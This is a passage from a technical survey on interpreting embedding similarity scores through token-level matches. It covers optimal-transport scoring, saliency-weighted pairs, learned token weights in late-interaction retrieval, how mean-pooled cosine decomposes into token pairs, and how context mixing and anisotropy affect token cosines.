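All the rules so far take a finished model and pair its tokens afterwards. In *Toward Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity via Optimal Transport-based Contrastive Sentence Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead made a transport distance the score itself. They start from balanced transport with equal masses and 1 minus the cosine as the cost. Since that is too slow for training, they relax it as Kusner and colleagues did, once in each direction, and average the results to get the relaxed contextualised token mover's distance (RCMD). The matching similarity, s(A, B), is the plain average of BERTScore's recall and precision, so it amounts to best matching in both directions. In the toy example it gives (0.80 + 0.73) / 2, or about 0.77. Tokens can again share a partner, so "sleep" is paired with both "doze" and "quietly". The advantage over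 the exact transport plan is that the good pair sleep–doze keeps its full strength.

The training method, CLRCMD, adapts BERT or a similar model called RoBERTa to this score. Its data are sentences that come with one sentence that follows from them and one that contradicts them. For a sentence sᵢ with the following sentence sᵢ⁺, training minimises:

L = −log( exp(s(sᵢ, sᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ [ exp(s(sᵢ, sⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(sᵢ, sⱼ⁻)/τ) ] )

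The sum runs over all examples in the training batch, sⱼ⁻ is a contradicting sentence, and τ is a constant that Lee and colleagues set to 0.05. A smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity. As with ColBERT, the training data only shows which sentences belong together, so the model has to learn how close individual tokens are indirectly.

To check whether building the score from explicit token pairs made it less accurate, Lee and colleagues compared CLRCMD with SimCSE, which trains on the same kind of data but compares pooled vectors. They measured how closely each model's ranking of sentence pairs matched human similarity ratings on seven benchmarks. With BERT, the average correlation (times 100) was 82.11 for CLRCMD and 81.67 for the mean-pooled version of SimCSE. With RoBERTa, it was 82.76 for CLRCMD, 82.28 for mean pooling and 82.52 for [CLS] pooling. The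 gains are under half a point and SimCSE was ahead on some benchmarks, so scoring with explicit pairs seems to be no less accurate than comparing pooled vectors.

Predicting similarities this way took about as long as with mean pooling for sentences of up to 48 tokens, which make up 98% of one of the benchmarks. When Lee and colleagues stored all token similarities during training, a batch of 64 didn't fit in their graphics processor's memory, but keeping only the best matches let them use batches of 128.

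Lee and colleagues also tested whether the pairs agree with human judgement, using image captions and news headlines in which people had marked the corresponding chunks (short phrases). They averaged the contributions of the token pairs within each pair of chunks and kept the chunk pairs in which each chunk was the other's best match. For the mean-pooled models, they used every token pair's contribution to the cosine of the pooled vectors. The table gives the F1 against the human alignments, in per cent.

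| Model | Training | Score | Captions | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | mean pooling | 82.45 | 85.98 |
| BERT | none | RCMD | 83.00 | 88.25 |
| BERT | SimCSE | mean pooling | 82.98 | 85.80 |
| BERT | CLRCMD | RCMD | 87.25 | 90.55 |
| RoBERTa | none | mean pooling | 61.68 | 52.01 |
| RoBERTa | none | RCMD | 82.44 | 88.92 |
| RoBERTa | SimCSE | mean pooling | 73.66 | 77.30 |
| RoBERTa | CLRCMD | RCMD | 84.93 | 88.45 |

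"None" means no training beyond the model's original pre-training. For BERT, most of the gain comes from training with the pair-based score. For RoBERTa, most of the gain comes from switching from mean pooling to RCMD, and further training slightly lowered the result for headlines. The choice of matching rule can therefore matter more than the training. People had already divided the sentences into chunks, so the task was easier than pairing raw tokens.

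The method is most useful for one of their sentence pairs, in which the sentences have the same structure and differ only in the date. The model gives high contributions to the identical words and low ones to the pairs that join "25" and "august" to "19" and "july", so a reader can see at once where the sentences differ.

### Weighting pairs by importance

None of this makes "Hauptstadt" ("capital") count for more than "von". *TRIAL* (Kang, Kim and Han) names articles and prepositions as a source of error in late-interaction search for this reason, and also names the splitting of words and phrases into separate tokens. Weighting words by rarity, as Corley and Mihalcea do, helps somewhat, but a word's weight stays the same regardless of how the model uses the word.

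*Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues, 2022) presents BTI, a method that derives the weights from the model. BTI explains the similarity of two paragraphs in a single-vector model with mean pooling.

1. It runs each paragraph through the model separately, averages the last-layer token vectors without the special tokens, and computes the cosine of the two averages.
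2. It computes the gradient of this cosine with respect to the input vectors of one paragraph, while holding the other paragraph fixed. The gradient has one number for each number in the input, which measures how much the cosine would change if that number rose slightly.
3. It multiplies each input number (the activation) by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and adds up the rest for each token. It then rescales the sums so that the lowest in the paragraph is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the token's saliency.
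4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the paragraphs swapped.
5. It combines tokens into words. A word's vector is the average of its tokens' last-layer vectors, and its saliency is the highest among its tokens. If "play" has a saliency of 0.1 and "ing" 0.8, "playing" gets 0.8.
6. It finds the best match of every word by cosine, in both directions.
7. It scores each pair by multiplying three numbers: the cosine between the words, the saliency of the first word and the saliency of the second.
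8. It groups the pair scores with MeanShift, a clustering method that determines the number of groups from the data, and shows the pairs in the two highest groups.

The product in step 7 is high only if all three numbers are high. In an example with two descriptions of sports shirts, "shirt" and "shirt" have a cosine of 0.95 and a pair score of 0.30, "running" and "sports" have 0.84 and 0.11, and "ventilating" and "breathable" have 0.82 and 0.56. BTI therefore puts "ventilating" and "breathable" first, a property that both fabrics share, while sorting by cosine would put the obvious pair, "shirt" and "shirt", first.

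BTI computes saliencies from the model's actual score, which makes it better grounded than plain best matching on a single-vector model. The pairing does not come from that score, because step 6 compares last-layer word vectors one by one, while the model compares only their averages. Each saliency also measures a word's effect on similarity to the other paragraph as a whole. If "gloves" and "fabric" both have high saliencies, the product is high even if the two words are unrelated, and only the cosine can keep the pair's score low.

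### How well BTI did in tests

Malkiel and colleagues first checked that the explanations depend on what the model has learned. They used a parameter-randomisation test, which runs the method on the trained model and again on a copy with random weights. If the explanations stay the same, they don't reflect what the model has learned. The paper shows two pairs of clothing descriptions. For the first pair, BTI with random weights highlighted connecting words such as "and" and paired "cuffs" with "pleats". With the trained weights, it paired "denim" with "jeans" and identified both items as T-shirts. For the second pair, the random version highlighted two full stops and missed that both items were T-shirts.

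Two examples with no overall figure are weak evidence, and the test is easy for BTI to pass. BTI's saliencies and pairs both come from the model's own vectors, so random weights were bound to change them. Plain best matching would probably pass for the same reason, even on a model whose score ignores the word vectors.

The human evaluation was larger. Five judges rated explanations for 100 pairs of fashion items from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which method had produced them. These are the average ratings:

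| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| BTI | 4.3 |
| BTI with gradients only | 3.9 |
| Plain gradients | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 |
| BTI with the last layer instead of the input | 2.6 |
| Word rarity and word2vec | 2.5 |
| BTI with activations only | 2.4 |

Integrated gradients is a standard attribution method that averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The word-rarity method computes pair scores the same way as BTI, but with fixed word weights and word2vec similarities. Its low rating suggests that weights from the model are worth using, although BTI also had better word vectors.

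Mean pooling probably explains the poor result for the last layer. It gives every last-layer token vector the same weight, so the gradient is identical for all tokens. Only the activations can distinguish tokens, which fits the rating being close to that of the version with activations alone.

The ratings measure plausibility, since the judges couldn't know what the model had computed. For the two gradient methods, the judges rated highlighted words rather than pairs. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline, best matching with the same model's vectors and no weights, so it can't show how much the saliencies improve the list.

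### Learned weights in late-interaction models

In a late-interaction model the weights can be part of the score:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

Weighting the tokens changes how much each best match contributes to the score, but not which tokens are matched. If an explanation lists each pair's similarity multiplied by its weight, the listed values still add up to the score. Several models from 2026 learn such weights.

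*Incorporating Token Importance in Multi-Vector Retrieval* (S, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives each token in the vocabulary one weight and leaves ColBERTv2's vectors unchanged. It uses distances between vectors instead of ColBERT's cosines, but both pick the same nearest token when the vectors have length 1. With weights based only on word rarity, the share of relevant documents in the top ten rose by an average of 1.28% on 13 search datasets. With weights learned from a small number of labelled examples, it rose by an average of 3.66%, and by 14.27% on the dataset that gained the most. Each token has the same weight in every query, so "to" counts equally in "how to cook rice" and "flights to Rome".

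*SmallReason-ColBERT* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) computes each query token's weight from its vector, so the weight can depend on the context. The method freezes a small late-interaction model and trains 129 additional parameters, which turn each vector into a weight between 0 and 1. On BRIGHT, a search benchmark whose questions require reasoning, ranking quality rose from 19.61 to 21.41 out of 100. Most of the gain came from three of the benchmark's twelve parts, which contain long coding and mathematics questions. On ordinary keyword search, quality fell by about a point.

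A model can also match each query token to several tokens. When Abdallah and colleagues averaged the four highest similarities for each query token instead of using only the highest, quality rose slightly further, to 21.66. An explanation of a similarity score computed this way would need to include four matches for every query token.

Counting every token equally is a bigger problem with images. *OmniEVIE* (2026) describes a search model for text and images in which background patches dominated the unweighted sum. Any query token could also match any candidate moderately well, and together these matches outweighed the real one. The model therefore gives each query token a weight, from about 0.55 to 1.8, based on ten features such as how much the token differs from its neighbour and from the rest of the query. It also estimates how high the best match would score in an unrelated document,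 about 0.39 per query token, and boosts matches that score well above that level.

Learned weights may not favour the words that a person would underline. Abdallah and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the weights and word rarity. In a question about Hadley cells (a pattern of air circulation) in Jupiter's atmosphere, "What" and "to" got weights of 1.00, while "Jupiter" got 0.52 and "Hadley" 0.49. They suggest that the weights favour words that mark what the question is asking for. A faithful list of this model's strongest pairs could well start with "What" and "to".

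One also cannot simply hide the pairs with low weights. When Abdallah and colleagues set every weight below 0.95 to zero, ranking quality on ten parts of BRIGHT dropped from 20.16 to 16.02. The many pairs with moderate weights together determine much of the ranking, and a short list of the highest-weighted pairs would leave them out.

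## Do the matched pairs add up to the model's score?

The matched pairs add up to the score in a late-interaction model, because its score is the sum of the best matches. A single-vector model with mean pooling also computes a sum over token pairs, but it includes every pair, so the best matches are only a few of the terms. With [CLS] or last-token pooling, the matched words' vectors usually aren't part of the score.

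### Late-interaction models

Even here, the list has to include any padding vectors, which most late-interaction models add to short queries, according to Jääsaari and colleagues.

Reducing storage can also make it harder to tell which tokens match. *PyLate* (2025), which describes a software library for late-interaction models, mentions a method that merges a document's token vectors after encoding. This can halve the size of an index without making search worse. The similarities still add up to the score, but a query token's best match may be a merged vector that represents several document tokens.

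Some models add a second ingredient to the score. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) presents a hybrid that compares token vectors and also a vector for each whole text. Its score is:

score(q, d) = C(q) + β ( Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ) + λ · g(q, d) )

Here g(q, d) is the similarity of the two whole-text vectors, β and λ are constants, and C(q) depends only on the query, so it can't change the order of the documents. The model cuts each whole-text vector into three pieces and stores them among the token vectors, which lets an ordinary search engine compute everything in one MaxSim. An extra number at the front of each vector separates the token vectors from the whole-text pieces, and in tests no query token matched a whole-text piece. The token pairs explain the first part of the bracket exactly but don't explain the second.

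### What lies beyond the best match

MaxSim ignores most of the similarity matrix. A query word with five close matches in a document counts no more than one with a single, equally close match. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) tests whether the ignored similarities hold useful information.

They examined the queries where ColBERT-Zero, a late-interaction model, failed to put the relevant document in its top ten. For each document, they sorted the similarities between all its tokens and the query tokens from highest to lowest. They then compared the missed document with three irrelevant ones: the top result, the document ranked just below the missed one, and the lowest-ranked document. If MaxSim were discarding useful information, the missed document should have compared more favorably with the irrelevant ones further down the sorted similarities.

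Over 201 failed queries from 13 small datasets, Edy and colleagues found no clear difference on average between the missed document and the top result. On one dataset, NanoArguAna, the missed document overtook the top result after about the first tenth of its tokens, but that finding is based on 15 queries. A second model, jina-embeddings-v4, showed no such pattern on any dataset. Results for successful queries were similar to those for failed ones.

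I would expect roughly this from models trained with MaxSim, since training does little to put information in the similarities that the score ignores. Averaging over all query tokens could also hide a difference that exists only for the few important tokens. Abdallah and colleagues got a small gain from averaging the top four matches, which suggests that the remaining similarities are not entirely useless. In any case, the result doesn't carry over to mean pooling, where the rest of the matrix is part of the score.

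### Mean pooling adds up every pair

Let text A have n token vectors aᵢ with mean p, and text B have m token vectors bⱼ with mean q. The dot product of two sums is the sum of all the dot products between their terms, so:

p · q = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ · (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ

Dividing by the lengths of the two means gives the cosine:

cos(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ / (n m ‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The score is thus the average dot product over all token pairs, divided by the product of the lengths of the two mean vectors. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses the same identity to compute the average cosine between one text and a whole training set while storing only one vector for the set.

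In the toy example, "cats sleep" has the mean (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, and "kittens doze quietly" has the mean (0.2, 0.67), with length 0.70. The six similarities in the matrix add up to 2.6. Dividing that by 6 × 0.71 × 0.70 gives 0.88, using the unrounded lengths. The two best pairs, cats–kittens and sleep–doze, contribute 1.6 of the 2.6. The other four contribute 1.0, including −0.8 from cats–quietly.

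The list of matches is also misleading about how much each word matters. "Cats" and "sleep" both have a best match of 0.8, so they look equally important. But the row for "cats" adds up to 0.6 and the row for "sleep" to 2.0. "Sleep" accounts for 0.68 of the final 0.88 and "cats" for only 0.20, because "quietly" cancels the entire contribution from "kittens".

In longer texts, the best matches make up a much smaller part of the sum. Two 20-token sentences have 400 pairs, of which 20 are best matches, one for each token in sentence A. If the best matches average 0.8 and all pairs average 0.5, the best matches account for 16 out of 200, or 8%. An average of 0.5 is realistic for many transformers, whose token vectors tend to point in similar directions.

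The choice between all pairs and best matches also affects what a model learns. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to recognise whether two passages have the same authors. The models had the same starting model, training data and loss. The late-interaction version had a recall of 48.5% in the top 20 results, compared with 12.1% for the mean-pooled version.

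### The same matches, different scores

If we delete "quietly" and hold the other vectors fixed, the mean of B becomes (0.7, 0.7). This points in the same direction as the mean of A, so the cosine rises from 0.88 to 1.00. The best matches of "cats" and "sleep" don't change, so MaxSim from A stays at 1.6. Holding the other vectors fixed is a simplification for an encoder, where deleting a word changes its neighbours' vectors. It is accurate with causal attention, because "quietly" comes last.

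Changing the length of the vector for "quietly" has a similar effect. The dot product in the formula depends on length as well as direction:

aᵢ · bⱼ = ‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Matching tokens by cosine ignores the lengths of their vectors. A long vector has more influence on the mean than a short one in the same direction, but both have the same cosines with other tokens.

| Text B | Best matches for "cats" and "sleep" | MaxSim from A | Cosine of the means |
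|---|---|---|---|
| "kittens doze quietly" | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| "quietly" deleted | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| vector for "quietly" doubled | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| vector for "quietly" halved | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.97 |

The cosine between the two texts can also be higher than any of the token matches. If B consisted of two tokens that both had the vector (0.71, 0.71), the cosine would again be 1.00, but the best matches would be only 0.71 each. Mean pooling can map different sets of token vectors to the same point.

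Real models may make use of vector length. In *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to bring similar sentences together and push others apart. They argue mathematically that this training makes the length of a word's vector reflect how much the word reveals about the rest of the sentence. They assume that the model compares sentences by dot product, and they ignore the effect of context on the vectors.

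Their experiments measured how strongly each input word affected the sentence vector. In mean-pooled MPNet, a word's informativeness explained 0.6% of the variation in these weights before such training and 21.6% afterwards. In mean-pooled BERT, training hardly changed this share, but it made the weights rise about twice as steeply with informativeness. Some of this weighting may happen in the attention layers rather than in the final vector lengths, and many transformers end with a normalisation step that makes the lengths more even. The loss from cosine matching therefore probably varies a lot between models, and a developer can check a particular model by printing its final vector lengths.

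### Dropped tokens and later steps

Special tokens still count toward the mean after they are removed from the list. Suppose both toy texts also end in [SEP], with the vector (1, 0) in each. The 12 pairs now add up to 5.2, and the cosine is 0.91. The six word pairs still contribute 2.6, so half of the sum comes from pairs that include [SEP]. Keeping [SEP] in the list isn't much better for the reader, because "cats" would then match it at 1.0 and "kittens" would disappear from A's side.

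*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) traces the similarity score of mean-pooled BERT back to its inputs and finds that [SEP]–[SEP] pairs make the strongest positive contribution. Leaving these pairs out of the list creates a gap between the list's total and the model's score. Removing punctuation causes the same kind of gap.

The decomposition also depends on what the model does during and after pooling. Vasileiou and Eberle also use a pooling layer that computes a weight for each token before combining the vectors. The decomposition still holds if each dot product is multiplied by the weights of its two tokens. EmbeddingGemma 2 multiplies the mean by a matrix, so the pairs add up to the score only if we first multiply every token vector by that matrix. Cosines between the raw token vectors are measured in a different space from the one where the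 model compares the texts. If a model applies a non-linear layer after the mean, its score no longer splits exactly into token pairs.

### Text length

The lengths of the mean vectors, ‖p‖ and ‖q‖, don't appear in any list of pairs across the two texts. They depend on how similar the tokens within each text are to one another:

‖p‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ · aₖ

Token vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens their mean. They cancel more completely when there are more of them, so the number of tokens alone can change the score.

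Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, work out the size of this effect. They treat each token vector as a shared vector μ plus random noise. The average dot product between two texts is then about ‖μ‖², however long the texts are. But a longer text averages away more of its noise, so its mean gets shorter and the cosine rises:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / ( √(1 + ρ/n) · √(1 + ρ/m) )

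Here ρ is the ratio of the noise to the shared part, both measured as squared lengths. It is about 41 in the simulation. The formula gives two random texts with no content in common a cosine of 0.71 when both have 100 tokens, and 0.79 when one is lengthened to 333 tokens.

Mitra and Kumar also compared English sentences with their translations in Mistral-7B, a language model not trained for embeddings. The ratio of the two token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German. The effect should be weaker in models whose token vectors share less of a common direction. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the effect almost vanished with mean pooling.

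A complete explanation of a mean-pooled score is still easy to compute. Dividing every dot product by n m ‖p‖ ‖q‖ gives a matrix of contributions that add up exactly to the cosine. Lee and colleagues used such contributions for their mean-pooled baselines. But two 20-token sentences produce 400 contributions, mostly small and some negative, and any short list taken from them is incomplete again. The contributions also don't predict how the score changes when a word is removed. "Quietly" contributes −0.07 to the toy score, but deleting it raises the score by 0.12 because this also changes the length of the mean vector.

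### [CLS] and last-token pooling

With [CLS] pooling, the score is the cosine similarity between the two texts' [CLS] vectors, which is one cell of the similarity matrix. The other cells contain similarities between vectors that aren't used to compute the score. A program that removes special tokens by default removes the cell that equals the score.

Last-token pooling works the same way with the final tokens, as in the Qwen3-Embedding example. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) describes the end marker's vector as representing the cumulative meaning of the whole input, but the last-layer similarity matrix doesn't show how each word contributed to that vector.

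Replacing the model's pooling with a mean produces a different model, so a breakdown of the new similarity score wouldn't be evidence about the original score. *M3DR* (2025) reports that a system for searching document images scored 49.3 out of 100 on ranking quality with last-token pooling and 35.9 with mean pooling.

### When the matches still rank texts as the model does

A search engine needs only the order of the documents, so matches that don't add up to the score could still agree with the model about which document is better. For mean pooling we can work out when this is guaranteed. Take a fixed query A, assume all token vectors have length 1, and write M for the average best match of the query tokens. Let g be the gap between M and the average of all pairs. Then:

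cos(p, q) = (M − g) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The query's ‖p‖ is the same for every document. If g and ‖q‖ are too, a higher M always means a higher cosine, so the two rankings agree. In the toy example, deleting "quietly" reduces g from 0.37 to 0.10 and increases ‖q‖ from 0.70 to 0.99, so the cosine can change while M stays at 0.8.

The condition is hard to meet when documents differ in length. Each additional token adds another chance of a high maximum but need not raise the average of all pairs, so g tends to grow. Edy and colleagues point out that this bias toward longer documents is strict with causal attention, because adding text at the end leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, so MaxSim cannot fall.

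They also found the bias in practice. The irrelevant passages that jina-embeddings-v4, a causal late-interaction model, retrieved were much longer than the relevant ones. Qwen3-Embedding, a causal single-vector model, retrieved irrelevant passages much closer in length to the relevant ones. Two late-interaction models with bidirectional attention showed the bias only for very short and very long passages. The models differ in more than their scoring, but ranking documents by their matched pairs is likely to move long documents up.

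The rankings also agree when the token vectors within each text lie close together. Let u and v be the directions of the two pooled vectors, scaled to length 1, and suppose every token vector is within a distance δ of its text's direction. For any pair of tokens:

aᵢ · bⱼ − u · v = (aᵢ − u) · bⱼ + u · (bⱼ − v)

Each term on the right is at most δ in size, so every similarity in the matrix, and therefore the average best match, is within 2δ of the model's score. If the model's scores for two documents differ by more than 4δ, the average best match puts them in the same order as the model's score does. The proof doesn't require u and v to come from means, so it also applies to [CLS] and last-token pooling, provided that the word vectors lie close to the [CLS] or last-token vector.

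Trained embedding models tend to lose less information about the spread of token vectors when they average them. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on a scale from 0 to 1, where a pair of texts scores high if their means are similar but their tokens are spread out differently. Over about half a million pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT averaged 0.396 and GTE-base, an embedding model built from it, averaged 0.018. Hara and colleagues attribute the low values to token vectors that bunch together within each text. But for all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the measure rose from 0.242 to 0.313 after training.

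If bunching makes the two rankings more similar, switching from the pooled cosine to MaxSim should matter less after such training. *ProtSent* (2026) tests the switch on proteins, where the tokens are amino acids. It raised ranking quality, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.182 for a general protein model and by only 0.045 for a version of the same size fine-tuned for similarity. Using MaxSim only to reorder the pooled cosine's top 100 results preserved 99.8% of the quality of a full MaxSim search. The two scores thus largely agreed on which proteins belonged in the top 100 and differed more in how they ordered them.

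Late-interaction models give less reason to expect agreement. *EigenLI* (2026) reports that a score that in effect adds up the squared similarities between all query and document tokens performs poorly compared with MaxSim. This fits what Khattab and Zaharia found when they tried average similarity in ColBERT.

Close agreement between the rankings doesn't make the pairs a good explanation, however. When all of a text's token vectors are nearly identical, every cell of the matrix is close to the model's score, and the best match for each token depends on tiny differences. "Bank" would be almost as similar to "noon" as to "branch". The average similarity of the best matches would follow the score closely, but the average over random pairs would follow it almost as well.

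## What does it mean when two token vectors are close?

A token's vector contains more than the word printed beside it in a list of matches. Two vectors can also be close for reasons that have little to do with what either text says.

### How "not" gets into "good"

Take the sentences "The food was good" and "The food was not good". Both begin with the same starting vector for "good". In the first layer, "good" in the second sentence gives some attention to "not", and a share of the value vector of "not" goes into the new vector for "good". The layer doesn't throw the old vector away. It adds the collected values to it, a step called the residual connection, and rescales the result:

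new vector = LN( x + Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ )

Here x is the current vector of "good", αⱼ is its attention to token j, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and LN is the rescaling (layer normalisation). The next layer repeats the process with the new vectors. By then the vector of "food" may also contain information from "not", so "good" can receive that information indirectly through "food".

Suppose "good" starts as (1, 0), and attention adds nothing to it in the first sentence but adds (0, 0.5) from "not" in the second. The two vectors are then (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.89. The list shows good–good at 0.89, but it doesn't show that "not" caused the 0.11 drop from 1. Real models may separate the two vectors more or less. In either case, the match is between two positions whose vectors hold information from their sentences.

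This mixing is why Opitz and colleagues caution that "token embedding alignment does not equate to input token alignment". How much the mixing affects a list of matches depends on how much information about each word remains in its vector.

### How much of the word survives

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this in BERT in two ways, using 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens, from a paraphrase dataset.

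They first tried to recover each input token from its vector. For each layer, they trained a linear map from that layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the nearest input vector in the same text. This found the right token 93% of the time even at the last layer. Without the map, the vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4, and the recovery rate then fell steadily.

They also measured how strongly each input affects each vector. With xᵢ for the input vector at position i and eⱼ for the vector at position j in some layer, the contribution of i to j is:

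cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The numerator is the size of the gradient of eⱼ with respect to xᵢ, and dividing by the sum makes the contributions to each vector add up to 1.

| After layer | Median contribution of the token's own input | Vectors to which another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

So at the last layer, nearly a third of the printed words are not the main contributor to the vector they label. This is compatible with the 93% accuracy, because picking the right token out of about 58 requires only a distinctive trace of it, and a contribution of 10.7% is about six times an equal share. But best matching compares the vectors directly, without a trained map to bring out the trace, so the 93% overstates how much the printed word determines its matches. Most of the rest of each vector comes from nearby tokens,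 and "not" usually stands near the word it negates.

Later work found much less mixing within each layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention step exactly into a part from the token itself and a part from the other tokens, and compares their lengths. Based on attention weights alone, other tokens contribute 97.1% of the output in BERT, but the average is 18.8% when the residual connection and the rescaling are included.

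But small amounts of mixing add up over many layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own part, 0.812¹², or about 8%, would remain after the last layer, not far from the 10.7% above. The estimate is crude because vector lengths aren't true shares and the calculation leaves out the feed-forward network in each layer. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) follow the mixing through the whole model by building a matrix of token-to-token contributions for each layer and multiplying the matrices together. There is no gold standard to check any of these measures against, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out while proposing another measure.

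Decoders also show heavy mixing. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits each token vector in GPT-2 Medium into the token's starting vector and everything the context has added. The starting vector has an average length of about 3.1, while the context part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two parts have a cosine of about −0.35, so the context partly cancels the original word. If we apply these averages to a single token at layer 23, its full vector is almost at right angles to its starting vector (cosine −0.03).

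Some tokens may store more context than others. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measures this by training a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vector, and highlights the role of punctuation in storing context. In the German example, the full stop's vector may have represented much of the sentence, which could help explain why four query tokens matched it.

### Why unrelated tokens can have high cosines

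Two token vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than average if randomly chosen pairs in the same layer average 0.99. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The averages are high because the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions.

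A few dimensions of the vectors often cause most of the crowding. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, so we can compute how much each one contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these contributions for 500,000 random token pairs. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the average cosine. In word2vec, the largest contribution from any one dimension was 3%.

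How a dominant dimension affects a list of matches depends on whether its value varies between tokens. Suppose we give every toy vector a third number, 3, so that "cats" becomes (1, 0, 3) and "kittens" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 3).

| Similarity of "cats" to | kittens | doze | quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Third number is 3 for all | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Third number is 1 for "kittens", 3 for the rest | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

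If all tokens have the same third number, the similarities rise and move closer together but keep their order. If "kittens" has a different third number, "doze" becomes the best match for "cats".

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions vary in practice. After they removed the top dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, so the token pairs that looked similar were largely different from before. In the last layer, the new cosines explained 21%. The dominant dimensions were strongly related to punctuation and to a token's position in the text, and they affected the model's predictions much less than they affected the cosines. Two tokens can therefore match partly because they have similar positions in their texts.

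Two corrections are common. Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between random words in the same layer. Like BERTScore's rescaling, this can't correct a wrong match. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors, which can change the matches. Standardising subtracts each dimension's average over a large sample of tokens and divides by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates.

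With a late-interaction model, however, pair similarities computed from standardised vectors no longer add up to the model's score, because the model computes that score from the raw cosines.

The baseline cosine between unrelated sentences varies widely among current embedding models. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) averaged each model's vectors over 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. When all vectors have length 1, the squared length of this average is the expected cosine of two unrelated sentences. The average had length 0.85 for e5-large-instruct and 0.19 for MiniLM-L6, so unrelated sentences would have a cosine of about 0.72 in the first and 0.04 in the second.

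Dominant dimensions also persist in some of these models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, the best alternative improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. In the nine where a few dimensions dominated, comparing the rank order of the numbers in each vector improved it by 0.053. Most models trained for similarity had well-spread vectors, but E5-Mistral did not. Both studies used pooled vectors, so anyone reading token matches should measure the baseline again on token vectors from the same model and layer.

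### What similarity training changes

*SimCSE* (2021) argues that training for similarity reduces crowding between texts by pushing the vectors of unrelated texts apart. But within a text, it can draw the token vectors closer together. Hara and colleagues found that GTE-base bunches a text's token vectors more tightly than BERT does, especially in the later layers. They suggest this is because training corrects only the mean of the token vectors, and the mean is more reliable if every token carries the same information.

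They also traced how the bunching arises. In both models, attention tends to pull a text's token vectors together, while the residual connection preserves differences between them. In GTE-base, the influence of those differences fell towards zero in the last layer. In such a model, a high cosine between two tokens may mainly reflect the similarity of the two texts, and a baseline from random texts won't reveal this.

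Huber and Opitz (2026), in *Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity*, compared token vectors before and after training on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They treated each sentence's tokens as a cloud of points and gradually increased a distance threshold r from zero. A token of sentence A enters the analysis when r reaches its distance to the nearest token of sentence B. Two tokens of A join the same group when some token of B lies within r of both. They recorded the distances at which groups appear and merge.

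Ties aside, the distances at which lasting new groups appear are the distances between a token of A and a token of B that are each other's best match. If another token of A were closer to the same token of B, those two would already be in a group, and the first token of A would join it immediately instead of starting a lasting new one.

For MiniLM-L6, training increased the distances between matched tokens in the least similar sentence pairs and hardly changed them in the most similar ones. Before training, the distances differed less between these two groups, so close matches were weaker evidence that two sentences had similar meanings. Even after training, the distances did not consistently track human ratings better than ordinary pooling did.

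### Which layer to read

The natural layer for explaining a score is the one the model computes it from, normally the last. Earlier layers, where each vector stays closer to its own word, are useful instead for finding words that correspond in meaning.

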